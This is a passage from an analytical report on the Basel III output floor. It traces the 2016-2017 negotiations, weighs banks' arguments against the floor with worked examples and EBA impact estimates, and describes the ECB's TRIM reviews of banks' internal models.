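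The European Commission opposed the floor more directly. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for financial services, said on 29 September that global standards did not need a common floor, according to MLex's *Global capital 'floor' will hurt EU banks, raise requirements, Dombrovskis says* (2016). He was speaking at a conference hosted by the European Banking Federation (EBF), the umbrella group for national bank associations, as Agence Europe's *Dombrovskis finds costs of proposed reforms to finalise Basel III framework excessive* (2016) notes.

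German officials went further in November. Felix Hufeld, president of the supervisor BaFin, called a new draft unacceptable for Germany (Reuters, *German financial watchdog says Basel IV draft bank rules unacceptable for Germany*, 2016). Andreas Dombret, a member of the Bundesbank's board, said Germany would not accept just any deal, according to Finadium's summary of a Bloomberg report. Because the Committee decides by consensus, German opposition put the whole package at risk. The EBA, the EU's banking agency, warned that the floor would hurt low-risk lending such as mortgages.

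Thomas Hoenig, vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, told reporters that the United States should not compromise. "Any country can walk away from stronger standards," he wrote in an e-mail that the Financial Tribune quotes.

Banks kept up the pressure as the Committee's next meeting approached. In their joint paper *Basel IV* (2016), the Dutch and several Nordic bank associations objected even to a 60 percent floor, the bottom of the Committee's range. On 23 November the European Parliament voted for a position that overall requirements must not rise significantly, as Agence Europe reported. Five days later, French and German bank associations released a joint letter to their finance ministers, Michel Sapin and Wolfgang Schäuble. They argued in *Basel IV* (FBF, BdB and VÖB, 2016) that the content of the deal mattered more than its timetable.

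### Santiago and the missed vote

The Committee met in Santiago, Chile, on 28 and 29 November 2016. The next day Ingves said that the outline of an agreement was clear and that he expected it to include an output floor, according to a Bloomberg report in Treasury & Risk. Dombret still said that preventing a floor was a German priority. According to the same report, Japan also defended models, as Europe did, and the United States was among their long-standing sceptics.

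Santiago did not settle the floor, but it softened much of the rest of the package. In *Look ahead*, from November 2017, Dombret said that the "Santiago compromise" recognised Germany's strict methods for assessing property risk, kept much of banks' freedom to use models, and halved the capital increase for German banks compared with the original proposals. He credited tough negotiating for the smaller increase. He had an obvious interest in describing the result that way, and he did not say how the Bundesbank had calculated the figure. But the EBF, which had no reason to flatter the Committee, also found that the package had improved.

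In a letter to Ingves on 19 December, the EBF (2016) acknowledged "a few interesting improvements over the original proposals" but asked the Committee to finish Basel III without any output floor and to keep IRB models for lending to companies. It wrote that Europe should not accept a floor that would put its banks at a disadvantage to those of other countries, notably the United States. By then banks had won much of what they wanted on the scope of models, and the letter focused on their remaining demands.

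GHOS, the Committee's oversight body, was to vote on the package in early January 2017, but it postponed the meeting. A trade-press column, GlobalCapital's *P&M Notebook* (2017), reported that the Bundesbank had threatened before Christmas to veto any output floor, and that the Committee had shelved plans to announce the floor's calibration, "thanks, perhaps, to that threat". The column names no source for the threat. The threat is plausible, since Dombret had said publicly that Germany might walk away, but its link to the postponement is a guess. Jens Weidmann, the Bundesbank's president, had said after Santiago that he wanted to conclude the talks by early January because uncertainty burdened banks.

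Politics in Washington may also explain the delay. Donald Trump was about to take office, and nobody in Europe knew what his administration would want. When the EU's finance ministers discussed the talks on 27 January, Dombrovskis said that there was still no concrete sign from the Americans and that the floor was the main obstacle. According to Agence Europe's *Finalisation of Basel III rules*, Spain's representative warned that the new administration would not necessarily be more sympathetic to Europe than the old one. Vítor Constâncio, vice-president of the European Central Bank (ECB), spoke of a hybrid solution that would restrict some models.

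### From a veto to five percentage points

German officials kept up their resistance into 2017, at least in public. Reuters' *Germany will not accept tougher rules for its small banks* (2017) reported that Dombret said in February that Germany would rather have no deal than a bad one. According to the Bundesbank, he also said that Europe would not apply the new rules alone if the Americans failed to apply them. But in March, in *Basel III*, he was largely satisfied with the state of the negotiations and listed the floor among a few unresolved items.

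Agence Europe's *Finalisation of Basel III regulations, Europe and America still differ* (2017) reported that the negotiators met in Luleå, Sweden, on 14 and 15 June 2017 and failed to agree on a draft that put the floor between 70 and 75 percent of a bank's total. For the imaginary bank, that range runs from RWA of 98 to 105, compared with 84 to 126 fifteen months earlier.

Negotiators closed the gap in October, according to a Bloomberg report in the BusinessMirror. Europe wanted a floor of 70 percent and the United States wanted 75, and an unnamed person with knowledge of the talks said the negotiators "split the difference". The Federal Reserve had pushed hardest for a strict floor, and France had opposed it most strongly. François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Banque de France, had said that 75 percent was unacceptable because the standardised approach would then be the binding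 constraint for half of all international banks. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, still insisted that there should be no major increase in capital requirements.

Stuart Graham, an analyst at Autonomous Research, estimated that a floor of 72.5 percent would raise the combined RWA of the 40 largest European banks by 14 percent, and that a floor of 75 percent would raise it by 17 percent. On these figures, Europe's main concession was to accept a floor at all, since the last few months of bargaining concerned a much smaller amount.

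None of these accounts mentions a calculation of how far banks' models understate risk, though one might expect the level of a floor to be based on one. When the deal was announced, Ingves said that some members had wanted a higher floor and others a lower one, and that for a negotiated result "72.5% is a good number", as quoted in American Banker's *Global regulators agree on capital 'floor' for remaining Basel rules* (2017).

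The floor's effect also depends on the standardised weights that the percentage multiplies, which the Committee had been rewriting too. For example, the Bundesbank explains that the Committee lowered the weight for small and medium-sized companies from 100 to 85 percent. If a bank held only such loans, a 72.5 percent floor would set its minimum average risk weight at 72.5 percent under the old weight and 61.6 percent under the new one. That difference is larger than the difference between floors of 70 and 75 percent. A country that disliked the floor could therefore gain as much by arguing about the standardised approach, which German officials did, as by arguing about the percentage.

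### What banks kept and what they lost

GHOS endorsed the deal on 7 December 2017. The table compares it with the earlier proposals:

| Element | Proposal, 2014 to 2016 | Deal of December 2017 | Result for banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans to banks and other financial institutions | No models | Foundation version only | Partly kept |
| Loans to the largest companies (group assets above €50 billion) | No models | Foundation version only | Partly kept |
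| Loans to other large companies | No advanced version above €200 million of revenue | No advanced version above €500 million | Partly kept |
| Specialised lending | No estimates by banks | No change to the existing methods | Kept |
| Shareholdings | No models | No models | Lost |
| Input floors | Minimum PD of 0.05 percent for most loans, and minimums for LGD and EAD | Minimums for all three, with the PD minimum still at 0.05 percent for most loans | Limited |
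| Fixed LGD in the foundation version, unsecured company loans | Stay at 45 percent | 40 percent | Eased |
| Operational risk | One standardised method | One standardised method, no models | Lost |
| Losses in value on derivatives when the other party's credit weakens | No models | No models | Lost |
| Output floor | 60 to 90 percent, perhaps also by type of exposure | 72.5 percent of the total, phased in from 2022 to 2027 | Limited, with delay |
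| New market-risk rules | Start in 2019 | Start in 2022 | Delayed |

In lending, where most of a large bank's risk lies, banks kept the right to model every kind of borrower they could model before. But for the borrowers with the fewest defaults, they lost the advanced approach and could no longer use their own estimates of loss given default (LGD).

The Committee also reduced the capital required under the foundation version. Besides lowering the fixed LGD, it removed a multiplier of 1.06 that had applied to RWA under IRB, as KPMG's *Basel Committee revised standards on the output floor* (2017) notes. For a loan to a larger company with a PD of 0.25 percent, the foundation weight under Basel II was 49.5 percent, or 52.4 percent with the multiplier. With an LGD of 40 percent and no multiplier, it is 44.0 percent, about a sixth lower. A bank that had been using the advanced version with a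 lower LGD would not gain in this way and might well need more capital for the loan.

Operational risk is the clearest case of regulators withdrawing permission to use internal models. In *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Basel Committee argued that requirements before the crisis had not covered some banks' losses and that models could not easily predict events such as fines for misconduct. Banks now use a formula based on their income and, in some cases, their past losses. But the Committee did not also raise capital requirements overall. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, had said that the first version of the formula would raise requirements substantially, and he expected the Committee to drop or greatly reduce that increase. At Santiago, Ingves promised that the revised version would not raise or lower capital requirements overall. That probably made the loss of the models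 easier to accept.

The long phase-in softened the output floor further. The percentage was to start at 50 in January 2022 and reach 72.5 in January 2027, more than nine years after the deal. Until then, a national supervisor could also limit the increase in a bank's RWA to 25 percent of the figure before the floor. For the imaginary bank, with modelled RWA of 76, the schedule would have worked like this:

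| Year | Floor | RWA the bank must use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 50% | 76 (floor of 70 has no effect) |
| 2023 | 55% | 77 |
| 2024 | 60% | 84 |
| 2025 | 65% | 91 |
| 2026 | 70% | 98, or 95 with the optional limit |
| 2027 | 72.5% | 101.5 |

GHOS left the treatment of government debt unchanged, and the Committee published a discussion paper on it instead. Analysts at ING, a Dutch bank, found the package somewhat less severe than they had feared.

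### How the negotiators described the result

Hufeld was unusually frank about the deal in BaFin's annual report for 2017 (*Basel III*). He said that he had not favoured a floor of 72.5 percent, "or any output floor for that matter", and that the deal was about the most BaFin could accept. He also said that "we successfully warded off" repeated attempts to discredit internal models completely and eliminate them. Germany would have refused any deal that eliminated them.

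EY's description of the camps supports part of this, since some people did want to end IRB modelling. But the Committee had already turned away from that idea when it published its proposals in March 2016, months before Germany threatened to leave the talks. After that, Germany and its allies fought off narrower threats, which were a much higher floor and the removal of models for specialised lending and for exposures to banks and the largest companies. Hufeld's fear was not unreasonable, because a 90 percent floor would have left models in place but let them reduce a bank's standardised requirement by no more than a tenth.

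In *Finalisation des réformes « Bâle III »* (2017), a statement from the ACPR, the French supervisor, Villeroy de Galhau called the deal the best possible agreement for France and Europe, and described it as fair, reasonable and final. The ACPR said that France had obtained a later start and a more realistic calibration for the market-risk rules. It also claimed credit for the output floor's timetable, and expected that no French bank would have to raise new capital to comply, because ordinary retained profits would cover the increase in required capital over so many years.

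The claim about the timetable is hard to confirm in full. By October 2017, analysts were already working from a proposal under which the floor would reach 75 percent by 2027, so the end date was not new in December. France may have won a later start or a more gradual increase.

The ACPR also said that France had secured the deletion of a clause providing for an interim review, which would have prolonged the uncertainty, and that there would be no Basel IV. This mattered to banks that wanted stable rules, but governments can still hold a review without such a clause, as the European Commission's 2026 consultation showed. Hufeld said that every member now had to put the rules into national law without cherry-picking or watering them down.

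These statements are useful evidence of what each authority wanted, because officials rarely gain by falsely claiming that they failed to get it. They are weaker evidence of which authority brought about each change, because a negotiator reporting to a national audience has reason to claim credit for every improvement, and several countries may have asked for the same one.

### Did the EU push for the floor?

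Arnal and Lannoo write that the EU was among those that pushed hardest for a credible backstop to internal models. They use this to argue that Europe would damage its own standing by weakening the floor now. They give no source for the claim, and most of the public evidence from 2016 and 2017 contradicts it. The Commission said the floor was unnecessary, the Bundesbank tried to prevent it, and France led the resistance to a high percentage. The Risk.net article *Europe's next chore* says it was the US representatives who insisted on the floor in 2017, which agrees with Bloomberg's account of the Federal Reserve.

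Some facts point the other way. Two of the people who brought about the deal held senior posts in the EU. Ingves ran Sweden's central bank, and Mario Draghi, who chaired GHOS, was president of the ECB. Ingves kept the floor in the package when much of Europe wanted it out, even though analysts expected Scandinavian banks to be among the most affected. But both men were acting as chairmen of international bodies, and neither spoke for the EU's governments.

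The Commission changed its position only after the deal. In September 2016 Dombrovskis argued that no common floor was needed. In a keynote speech on implementing Basel III, given after the deal, he said that the agreement was especially important for the EU because its banks relied on internal models whose reliability was in doubt. The EU did not push hardest for the floor, but it accepted the floor and then defended it, which may be enough for Arnal and Lannoo's argument about the EU's standing.

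### Banks' influence and governments' own aims

The public documents show that banks campaigned against the floor and had access to the people deciding on it. Bank associations wrote to finance ministers and to Ingves, and the EBF hosted the event at which Dombrovskis rejected the floor. Banks and European officials also asked for many of the same things, often in similar words. None of this shows that the banks persuaded the officials. For example, ministers adopted the phrase about specific regions of the world in July 2016, and in November the EBF's board called for a reform without a significant impact in any region. The EBF may have borrowed the idea from the ministers, or banks may have suggested it to them privately before July.

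European authorities also had motives of their own, apart from any lobbying. German supervisors believed that capital should follow risk, and Hufeld repeated this in BaFin's annual report after the negotiation, when he had little left to gain. The French authorities wanted to protect their country's system of guarantor-backed home loans. Ministers were worried about credit to the economy. Banks shared all of these concerns and also had money at stake, so it is hard to tell the influence of lobbying from that of the authorities' own views. GlobalCapital's columnist asked why Germany had not objected earlier, given that the Committee had been discussing a floor in public since December 2014. Germany may have objected late because the lobbying came late, or because the Committee did not publish a range for the floor until 2016.

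National interest can explain the strict American position just as well as principle can, because the floor would mostly affect other countries' banks. US regulators also relied more on their own stress tests than on IRB models. *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks* reports the Basel Committee's estimate that the floor would become the binding constraint for 41 percent of the European banks in its sample but only 6 percent of those in the Americas.

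The results give some indication of how much influence banks had. Banks got much of what they had asked for where European authorities took up a demand and kept pressing it, as they did for models of company lending. But the EBF's central demand in December 2016 was a Basel III without an output floor, which Germany's supervisors had also wanted but gave up to get a deal.

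## What did banks argue, and do the arguments hold?

When the EBF demanded a Basel III without an output floor, it drew on arguments that global bank associations had made in June 2016, in reply to the Committee's March proposals. These associations included the Institute of International Finance (IIF, 2016) and the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2016), an alliance of European, Asian and North American trade associations. In a joint response, the GFMA and three other industry groups called the proposals the most significant conceptual change to capital rules since Basel II.

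The IIF accepted that unexplained differences between banks' risk-weighted assets were too large and that risk-based capital needed some kind of backstop. For loans to banks and insurers, it proposed a compromise in which a model would only sort loans into fixed risk buckets, so that a modelled risk weight of 22.4 percent would become "bucket 2". GFMA suggested that regulators prescribe the probabilities of default and losses given default for such loans. Both wanted time for repairs to the models to take effect first. The IIF objected largely to the floor's level. It argued that a low floor could catch outliers, but that one between 60 and 90 percent would override the models across the whole industry.

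### Does the floor push banks toward riskier loans?

Suppose a bank can lend €1 million to either of two large, unrated companies. It estimates a probability of default of 0.25 percent for one and 1 percent for the other, and the loss given default is 40 percent for both. The Basel Committee's illustrative risk weights, scaled to that loss given default, are about 44 and 82 percent. The standardised risk weight is 100 percent for both.

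| | Safer company | Riskier company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modelled risk weight | 44% | 82% |
| Capital at 8 percent if the models decide | €35,200 | €65,600 |
| Capital at 8 percent if the floor decides | €58,000 | €58,000 |

When the floor binds, each loan adds 72.5 percent of its standardised weight to the bank's risk-weighted assets. Choosing the safer company then no longer saves the bank about €30,000 in capital. The riskier loan needs €7,600 less capital than before, and it carries a higher interest rate.

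The IIF predicted that banks would end up with "barbelled" balance sheets, with the very safe assets that liquidity rules require at one end and risky loans at the other, while the best borrowers moved to lenders outside bank regulation. A bank could try to avoid this by continuing to price loans on its own risk estimates, without taking the floor into account. The IIF said that some banks on the standardised approach had tried this, but their cheap loans to safe borrowers grew faster than the rest of the business, until there were too few profitable risky loans to subsidise them. It gave no figures, but the reasoning is sound.

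The incentive has a limit, because swapping safe loans for risky ones raises a bank's modelled RWA without changing its floor. The Committee's imaginary bank has modelled RWA of 76 and a floor of 101.5. If it moved about 67 of lending from companies like the first to companies like the second, its modelled RWA would determine its requirement again, and safer lending would once more reduce that requirement. The limit is loose, though, since 67 would be about 60 percent of the loans this bank models if they all had a standardised weight of 100 percent.

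Defenders of the floor reply that it applies to a bank's total RWA, so nothing changes for a bank whose models keep that total above 72.5 percent. They can also point out that the leverage ratio already treats the two companies alike. Both replies are correct, but a bank that the floor binds still has the incentive shown in the table.

A more serious problem is that the argument assumes the model has correctly identified the safer company. If the PD of 0.25 percent is too low, the bank saves €30,000 because it underestimated the risk. Behn and colleagues found that German banks understated risk most for the borrowers they rated safest. But the IIF used data from Global Credit Data, which pools banks' loan records, to show that models had overestimated defaults by large companies in every year from 2003 to 2013, even at the height of the crisis.

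The two findings can both be true. The IIF's chart covers large companies and averages across banks, so several cautious banks could mask an optimistic one. Some of its data also predates 2008, when by the IIF's account the first banks got approval to use IRB models, so a low estimate before then did not reduce a bank's capital requirement.

Better support for the banks comes from a study that the EBF and other associations commissioned from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics. In *EU Implementation of the Final Basel III Framework*, Næss-Schmidt, Jensen and colleagues (2019) found that the 20 banks the reforms would affect most lost an average of 0.20 percent of their financial assets to bad loans between 2007 and 2017, compared with 0.45 percent at the other banks. If the floor mainly caught banks that had disguised their risk, one would expect those 20 banks to have had higher loss rates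 than the others, but their average rate was less than half as high. However, ten years of losses are a poor guide to a one-in-a-thousand-year shock, even when they include a financial crisis.

### Is Europe hit unfairly?

European banks compared the reforms' effects in the EU and the Americas. Næss-Schmidt and colleagues cited an EBA estimate that the reforms would raise minimum requirements by 24 percent in the EU, against 1.5 percent in the Americas. They attributed much of the gap to mortgages, because American banks sell most of theirs to government-sponsored agencies, while European banks keep them. Once a bank sells a mortgage, the loan no longer counts toward its modelled or standardised RWA. A mortgage it keeps might have a modelled weight of 15.6 percent and a standardised weight of 30 percent, so a large book of such loans brings the bank's total RWA closer to the floor.

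This explains why the floor costs European banks more, but it doesn't show that the extra cost is unfair. The American bank needs no capital for the mortgage because someone else now bears the risk, while the European bank still bears it. The floor's fairness depends on whether 72.5 percent of the standardised weight is too much for that risk. Næss-Schmidt and colleagues argue that it is, since mortgage losses during the crisis were far higher in the United States than at EU banks. But those figures are averages, and some EU countries also had severe housing crashes.

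The complaint about companies without credit ratings is harder to answer. The standardised risk weight is 20 percent for a company with a top rating and 100 percent for one with no rating. For a bank bound by the floor, a €1 million loan therefore needs €11,600 of capital if the borrower has paid an agency for a rating and received the top one, and €58,000 if an identical borrower is unrated. Few European companies have ratings, so European banks meet this problem far more often than American ones, whose large clients tend to borrow by issuing rated bonds. The EU has introduced temporary relief for unrated companies, but a company qualifies only if the bank's own estimate of its probability of default is low enough, so the floor still depends partly on the models it is supposed to check.

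Comparing only the floor also leaves out the rest of each jurisdiction's rules. Arnal and Lannoo cite an ECB analysis that found the largest EU banks would face stricter requirements under current American rules than under CRR3, mainly because of a higher American surcharge for globally important banks. Mid-sized EU banks would face somewhat looser requirements under the American rules. Arnal and Lannoo warn that the ECB published little about its data and method, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size.

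### Does the floor duplicate other rules?

The IIF pointed out that the Committee already had a backstop, the leverage ratio, and said the floor would be a second one that gave only "an illusion of comparability". GBIC (2025), the joint committee of Germany's banking associations, still argues that having several safety nets makes the rules needlessly complex and creates undesirable incentives.

Whether the two rules overlap depends on what a bank lends. The leverage ratio requires Tier 1 capital (common equity plus certain other loss-absorbing securities) of at least 3 percent of a bank's exposures. The risk-based minimum for Tier 1 is 6 percent of RWA. For two kinds of loan from the examples above, the minimums per €100 lent are:

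| | Models | Output floor | Leverage ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortgage, PD of 0.5 percent | €0.94 | €1.31 | €3.00 |
| Unrated company, PD of 0.25 percent | €2.64 | €4.35 | €3.00 |

A bank that held only these mortgages would already have to meet the leverage ratio, so the floor would add nothing. Even with the standard buffer of 2.5 percent, the floor would require only €1.85, well below the leverage ratio's €3. For a bank that lent only to these companies, the floor would be much stricter than the leverage ratio. The charge of duplication therefore holds only for some balance sheets, and most large banks do both kinds of lending.

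The IIF also defended internal models by citing research from the rating agency Moody's, which found that capital relative to RWA predicted bank failures better than capital relative to unweighted assets. But if risk weights are informative, that is also a reason not to rely on the leverage ratio as the only backstop.

The overlap with Pillar 2 is easier to show. Suppose a supervisor distrusts the imaginary bank's models and adds a requirement of 2 percent of RWA. On modelled RWA of 76, that is 1.52. When the floor raises RWA to 101.5, the same 2 percent becomes 2.03, even though the floor has already addressed the supervisor's concern. Unless the supervisor reduces the add-on, the bank must hold extra capital twice for the same weakness. Arnal and Lannoo accept this complaint and propose changing Pillar 2 rather than the floor.

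### What would it cost?

On the day of the 2017 deal, the EBF (2017) warned that the floor could significantly harm Europe's economy, and that penalising low-risk loans, especially mortgages, could threaten the economy's financing. Estimates of the cost have since ranged from under €1 billion to €400 billion, in large part because they measure different things.

The effect of a single capital rule on a bank can be described with three different figures. If a bank must hold capital of 10 and actually holds 15, a new rule that raises the requirement to 12 increases it by 20 percent. The bank's shortfall is zero because it already holds more than 12. If it wants to stay 5 above the minimum, as investors may expect, it needs another 2.

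The EBA's *Cumulative Impact Assessment of the Basel Reform Package*, published with the deal, estimated a total shortfall of €39.7 billion. The EBA (2017) cautioned that its data came from the end of 2015 and did not include capital that banks had raised since. In 2019 it raised its estimate to as much as €135 billion, as GlobalCapital's *EBA* reported. Næss-Schmidt and colleagues took the €91 billion of the shortfall that was in common equity and calculated that banks would need up to €400 billion to keep their existing margins above the minimum. They described this as an upper estimate.

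The EBA has also repeatedly estimated the rise in minimum Tier 1 capital. Regulation Tomorrow and RegTech Analyst reported the first two estimates below. The trade site Financial Institutions News reported the next two in *EBA publishes Basel III implementation analyses* (2019) and a 2020 article. The last is from the EBA's *The European banking sector enters period of geopolitical uncertainty* (2026).

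| Data | Average rise in the minimum | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2015 | 12.9% | New rules on credit risk, operational risk and leverage, with the floor |
| End of 2017 | 16.7% | The same, plus the new market-risk and derivatives rules |
| Published August 2019 | About 25% | The full package, before the EU softened it |
| End of 2019 | 15.4% | The full package, before the pandemic |
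| End of 2025 | 4.7% | The floor's phase-in, with most of the other rules already in force |

The drop from 25 to 4.7 percent does not directly measure how wrong the earlier forecasts were, because most of the package took effect in January 2025 and its effect is already in the starting point of the latest estimate. The floor also accounted for only about 40 percent of the capital increase in one round of EBA monitoring, according to the Risk.net article *Output floor to drive Basel III capital increase at EU banks*.

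The latest figure is also too low in one respect, because it leaves out the effect of ending the EU's transitional relief for credit risk. Banks' reports to supervisors do not yet fully capture this relief, so the EBA entered its effect as zero. Another Risk.net article, *EU banks set for 6.7% capital hike on output floor tweaks removal*, reports an EBA analysis of what happens as the relief expires between 2030 and 2033. *Deutsche Bank projects €118bn RWA hit from output floor* reports that the bank expects the full floor to add €118 billion to its RWA before it takes any countermeasures, with €54 billion of that coming from the end of the relief.

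Estimates of the floor's effect have been rising again. The EBA's *Press releases* for autumn 2026 report a larger impact than its earlier projections did. *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) reports that the expected rise in Tier 1 requirements at the world's largest banks grew sixfold in the second half of 2025, but only to 1.8 percent.

The shortfall has shrunk much more clearly than the rise in requirements. The EBA now projects a shortfall of €424.8 million in 2030 and €12.7 billion once the relief has gone. EU banks have RWA of €10.2 trillion, so even the larger figure is only about 0.12 percent of that. The shortfall has shrunk mainly because banks have built up capital. Their average ratio of common equity to RWA rose from 11.5 percent at the end of 2014 to 16.3 percent at the end of 2025, and the full floor would lower it to about 15.3 percent.

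This weakens the warnings about how much new capital banks would have to find, but it does not prove that the capital was free. Banks could have lent against those retained profits or paid them out to shareholders, and some probably kept the money because they knew the floor was coming.

### Does it reduce lending and growth?

The argument about lending starts from the fact that shareholders expect a higher return than depositors and bondholders do. In the earlier example of a €200,000 mortgage with a PD of 0.5 percent, the floor raises RWA from €31,200 to €43,500. A bank aiming for a 16 percent capital ratio needs almost €2,000 more capital for that loan. If capital costs the bank 8 percentage points more than borrowed money, the extra cost is about €157 a year, or 0.08 percentage points on the interest rate.

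That is close to what Næss-Schmidt and colleagues found for the whole package. They estimated that a typical new homeowner would pay about €190 more a year, and that average loan rates would rise by 0.12 to 0.16 percentage points. Companies would then invest less, and GDP would be permanently lower by just over 0.5 percent. They put the benefit of fewer banking crises at 0.1 percent of GDP, which leaves a net loss of 0.4 percent.

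The cost estimate in this calculation is plausible, though a little high because shareholders in a safer bank may accept a lower return. The benefit estimate affects the result more and is much less certain. It relies on research suggesting that banks with capital ratios above 15 percent rarely come close to insolvency, so more capital would make them almost no safer. But these ratios are capital divided by RWA, so if banks' models understate risk, a reported 15 percent is really lower. The study had already assumed that the models do not understate risk.

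The ECB (2021), by contrast, expected moderate, temporary costs and lasting benefits. It also tested softer versions of the reform and found that weakening the floor reduced the long-term benefits without further reducing the short-term costs. The ECB also had a stake in the answer, since it supervises the largest euro-area banks and wanted the floor. Both results come from economic models run before the rule existed.

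The industry's own estimate also fell a long way when its consultants assumed a gentler design. Copenhagen Economics' *EU implementation of the final Basel III standard*, an update for the EBF, put the net cost of that design at around 0.1 percent of GDP. The EU has since adopted some of the relief that banks wanted, including for unrated companies. While that relief lasts, a figure nearer 0.1 than 0.4 percent probably summarizes the industry's case more fairly.

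There is little evidence so far to test these forecasts. Lending to households and companies in the EU grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, the floor's first year, according to the EBA's *Risk Assessment Report June 2026* (2026). Arnal and Lannoo also cite the euro area's central banks, which see no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending. But the floor was only 50 percent in 2025 and bound just two banks at the end of the year, so we can infer almost nothing from that growth about the effect of a 72.5 percent floor. Næss-Schmidt and colleagues worried that a bank short of capital may cut lending quickly because that is easier than issuing shares. With so few banks now facing a shortfall, a sudden cut across the sector looks unlikely, though it could still happen at an individual bank.

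### Which banks does the floor bind, and why do they disagree?

The EBA expects the floor to bind 33 banks once it applies in full, up from 2. These banks have the widest gaps between modelled and standardised RWA. Scope Ratings, a European rating agency, found the largest effect on the capital ratio at Crédit Agricole, which has plenty of capital to absorb it. In its sample, only Deutsche Bank and Nordea would fall below their requirements if the full rules applied immediately, and it expected both to recover quickly. The Risk.net article *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* put the average increase in RWA at 8 percent for 23 banks, using data from March 2025.

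The largest of these banks could not agree on what changes to request in the European Commission's 2026 consultation. According to *Europe's banks can't agree on how to fix the output floor*, some wanted to take market risk out of the calculation, while others wanted larger savings from their credit models.

The imaginary bank shows why. Its market risk is 2 under its models and 4 under the standardised approach. If the floor applied only to its other risks, with market risk added afterwards, its RWA would fall from 101.5 to 100.6. A second bank that has no market-risk model would count 4 in both calculations. The same change would raise its RWA from 101.5 to 102.6, because its market risk would no longer help to offset the low modelled weights on its loans.

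Permanent relief for unrated companies would be worth far more to a lender. If the 32 of standardised RWA in the bank's class B were loans to such companies, and their risk weight fell from 100 to 65 percent, the floor would drop from 101.5 to 93.4. Walker (2026) likewise found in *Rewriting the output floor* that, for the real banks, making the relief permanent would give the biggest reduction by 2033, while changes to market risk would help some banks and hurt others.

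The associations now mostly request changes that would spread the gains across more banks. According to Arnal and Lannoo's summary of its response, the EBF asks for longer relief, a floor that applies only to whole banking groups, and a more risk-sensitive calculation, with less emphasis on lowering the 72.5 percent floor itself. The EBF also wants the relief written into the standardised approach, where it would help banks that use no models. The FBF, in *Restoring Banking Competitiveness to Increase the EU's Financing Capacity* (2026), claims that its proposals would avoid tying up €42 billion of capital in France.

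Supervisors also disagree: France's ACPR wants permanent changes to the output floor, which its counterparts in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*). By December 2026, a senior ACPR official was arguing that repairs to the models had already dealt with the variability in risk-weighted assets (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*).

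### Which arguments survive?

The evidence gives the least support to the claim that the floor would severely cut lending to the European economy. The capital shortfall is small, and even the industry's consultants found that a softened version of the floor would have a modest economic cost. Banks also claimed that the floor treats Europe unfairly, but its larger effect there mostly reflects how far European banks' internal models lower their capital requirements.

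The floor does give the banks it binds an incentive to prefer riskier loans, it penalises unrated companies without good justification, and a supervisor can raise a bank's capital requirement twice for the same weak model. But the first two problems arise because the standardised approach gives very different borrowers the same risk weight, and the third arises in Pillar 2. Regulators could fix much of this by making the standardised weights finer, while keeping the floor at 72.5 percent. Finer weights would need facts about a borrower that are as informative as the bank's own estimate but outside the bank's control, and these are hard to find. Published accounts are one candidate for unrated companies. The EU's relief instead uses the bank's own estimate of the probability of default, which is more convenient but makes the standardised figure less independent of the bank and so less useful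 as a check.

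## Could supervisors have repaired the models instead of capping them?

If a bank's model understates risk, the obvious remedy is to correct the model. Bank associations argued for this in 2016, asking for time for repairs to take effect before any floor was imposed. The ECB had already begun this work with its Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM), which started in early 2016. In a presentation that April, Visnovsky (2016), a senior official at the French supervisor ACPR, pointed out that an earlier ECB exercise had not reviewed risk weights.

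In January 2017, when the Basel talks had stalled, GlobalCapital's *P&M Notebook* (2017) suggested that TRIM could serve the same purpose as the floor while giving supervisors much more discretion. People close to the ECB's supervisors stressed that TRIM would not replace the floor. The choice between a review and a floor matters most to a bank with sound models, because a review should leave its capital requirement unchanged, whereas the floor can still raise it.

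### How a model review works

In a TRIM investigation, inspectors asked the bank for data and documents, then spent about 14 weeks on site testing the model and interviewing staff. An expert from the ECB or another country's supervisor checked the draft report so that similar faults would get similar treatment. The bank could also comment on the draft. The process took around 30 weeks on average, according to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), the project's final report.

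Much of the work is checking whether the bank's estimates follow from its own records of defaults and recoveries. The faults can be simple. The ECB gives the example of a growing bank whose yearly default rate falls from 5.0 percent of 500 borrowers to 2.3 percent of 2,400 borrowers over seven years. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1 percent. In several investigations, inspectors found banks instead dividing total defaults by total borrowers over the whole period. In the example this gives 2.7 percent, because the recent years, when default rates were lower, have more borrowers and so count for more.

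The choice of years can matter more than the arithmetic. In another of the ECB's examples, the average default rate is 1.6 percent for 2005 to 2017 but only 0.8 percent for 2013 to 2017, a period that leaves out the financial crisis. For a mortgage with an LGD of 20 percent, using the shorter period would cut the risk weight from about 34 to 22 percent. The shorter period would meet the EU's legal minimum of five years of data, but the years must also reflect how widely default rates can vary.

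Even a correct average may rest on sparse or faulty data. Banks therefore have to add a margin of conservatism to their best estimate to cover likely errors. If the best estimate of a mortgage's PD is 1 percent and the bank adds a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the risk weight rises from 25.1 to 28.3 percent. Inspectors check whether the bank has included a margin and how the bank calculated it.

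Inspectors record each fault as a finding and grade its impact from F1 (low) to F4 (very high). The ECB then sends the bank a binding decision. For most findings, the bank must document, justify or change something by a deadline. If the fault leaves the bank with too little capital in the meantime, the ECB can also impose a limitation, which stays in force until the ECB confirms the repair. A limitation may add a percentage to the bank's estimates or its RWA, or set a minimum for them. For a company loan with a PD of 0.25 percent and an LGD of 30 percent, a minimum LGD of 45 percent would raise the illustrative Basel II risk weight from 33.0 to 49.5 percent.

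### What TRIM found

The ECB carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. It reviewed almost all the banks' models for market risk and for losses when a trading partner defaults. The credit models it reviewed covered about two thirds of the relevant lending. It left out operational risk models because the Basel Committee was about to abolish them.

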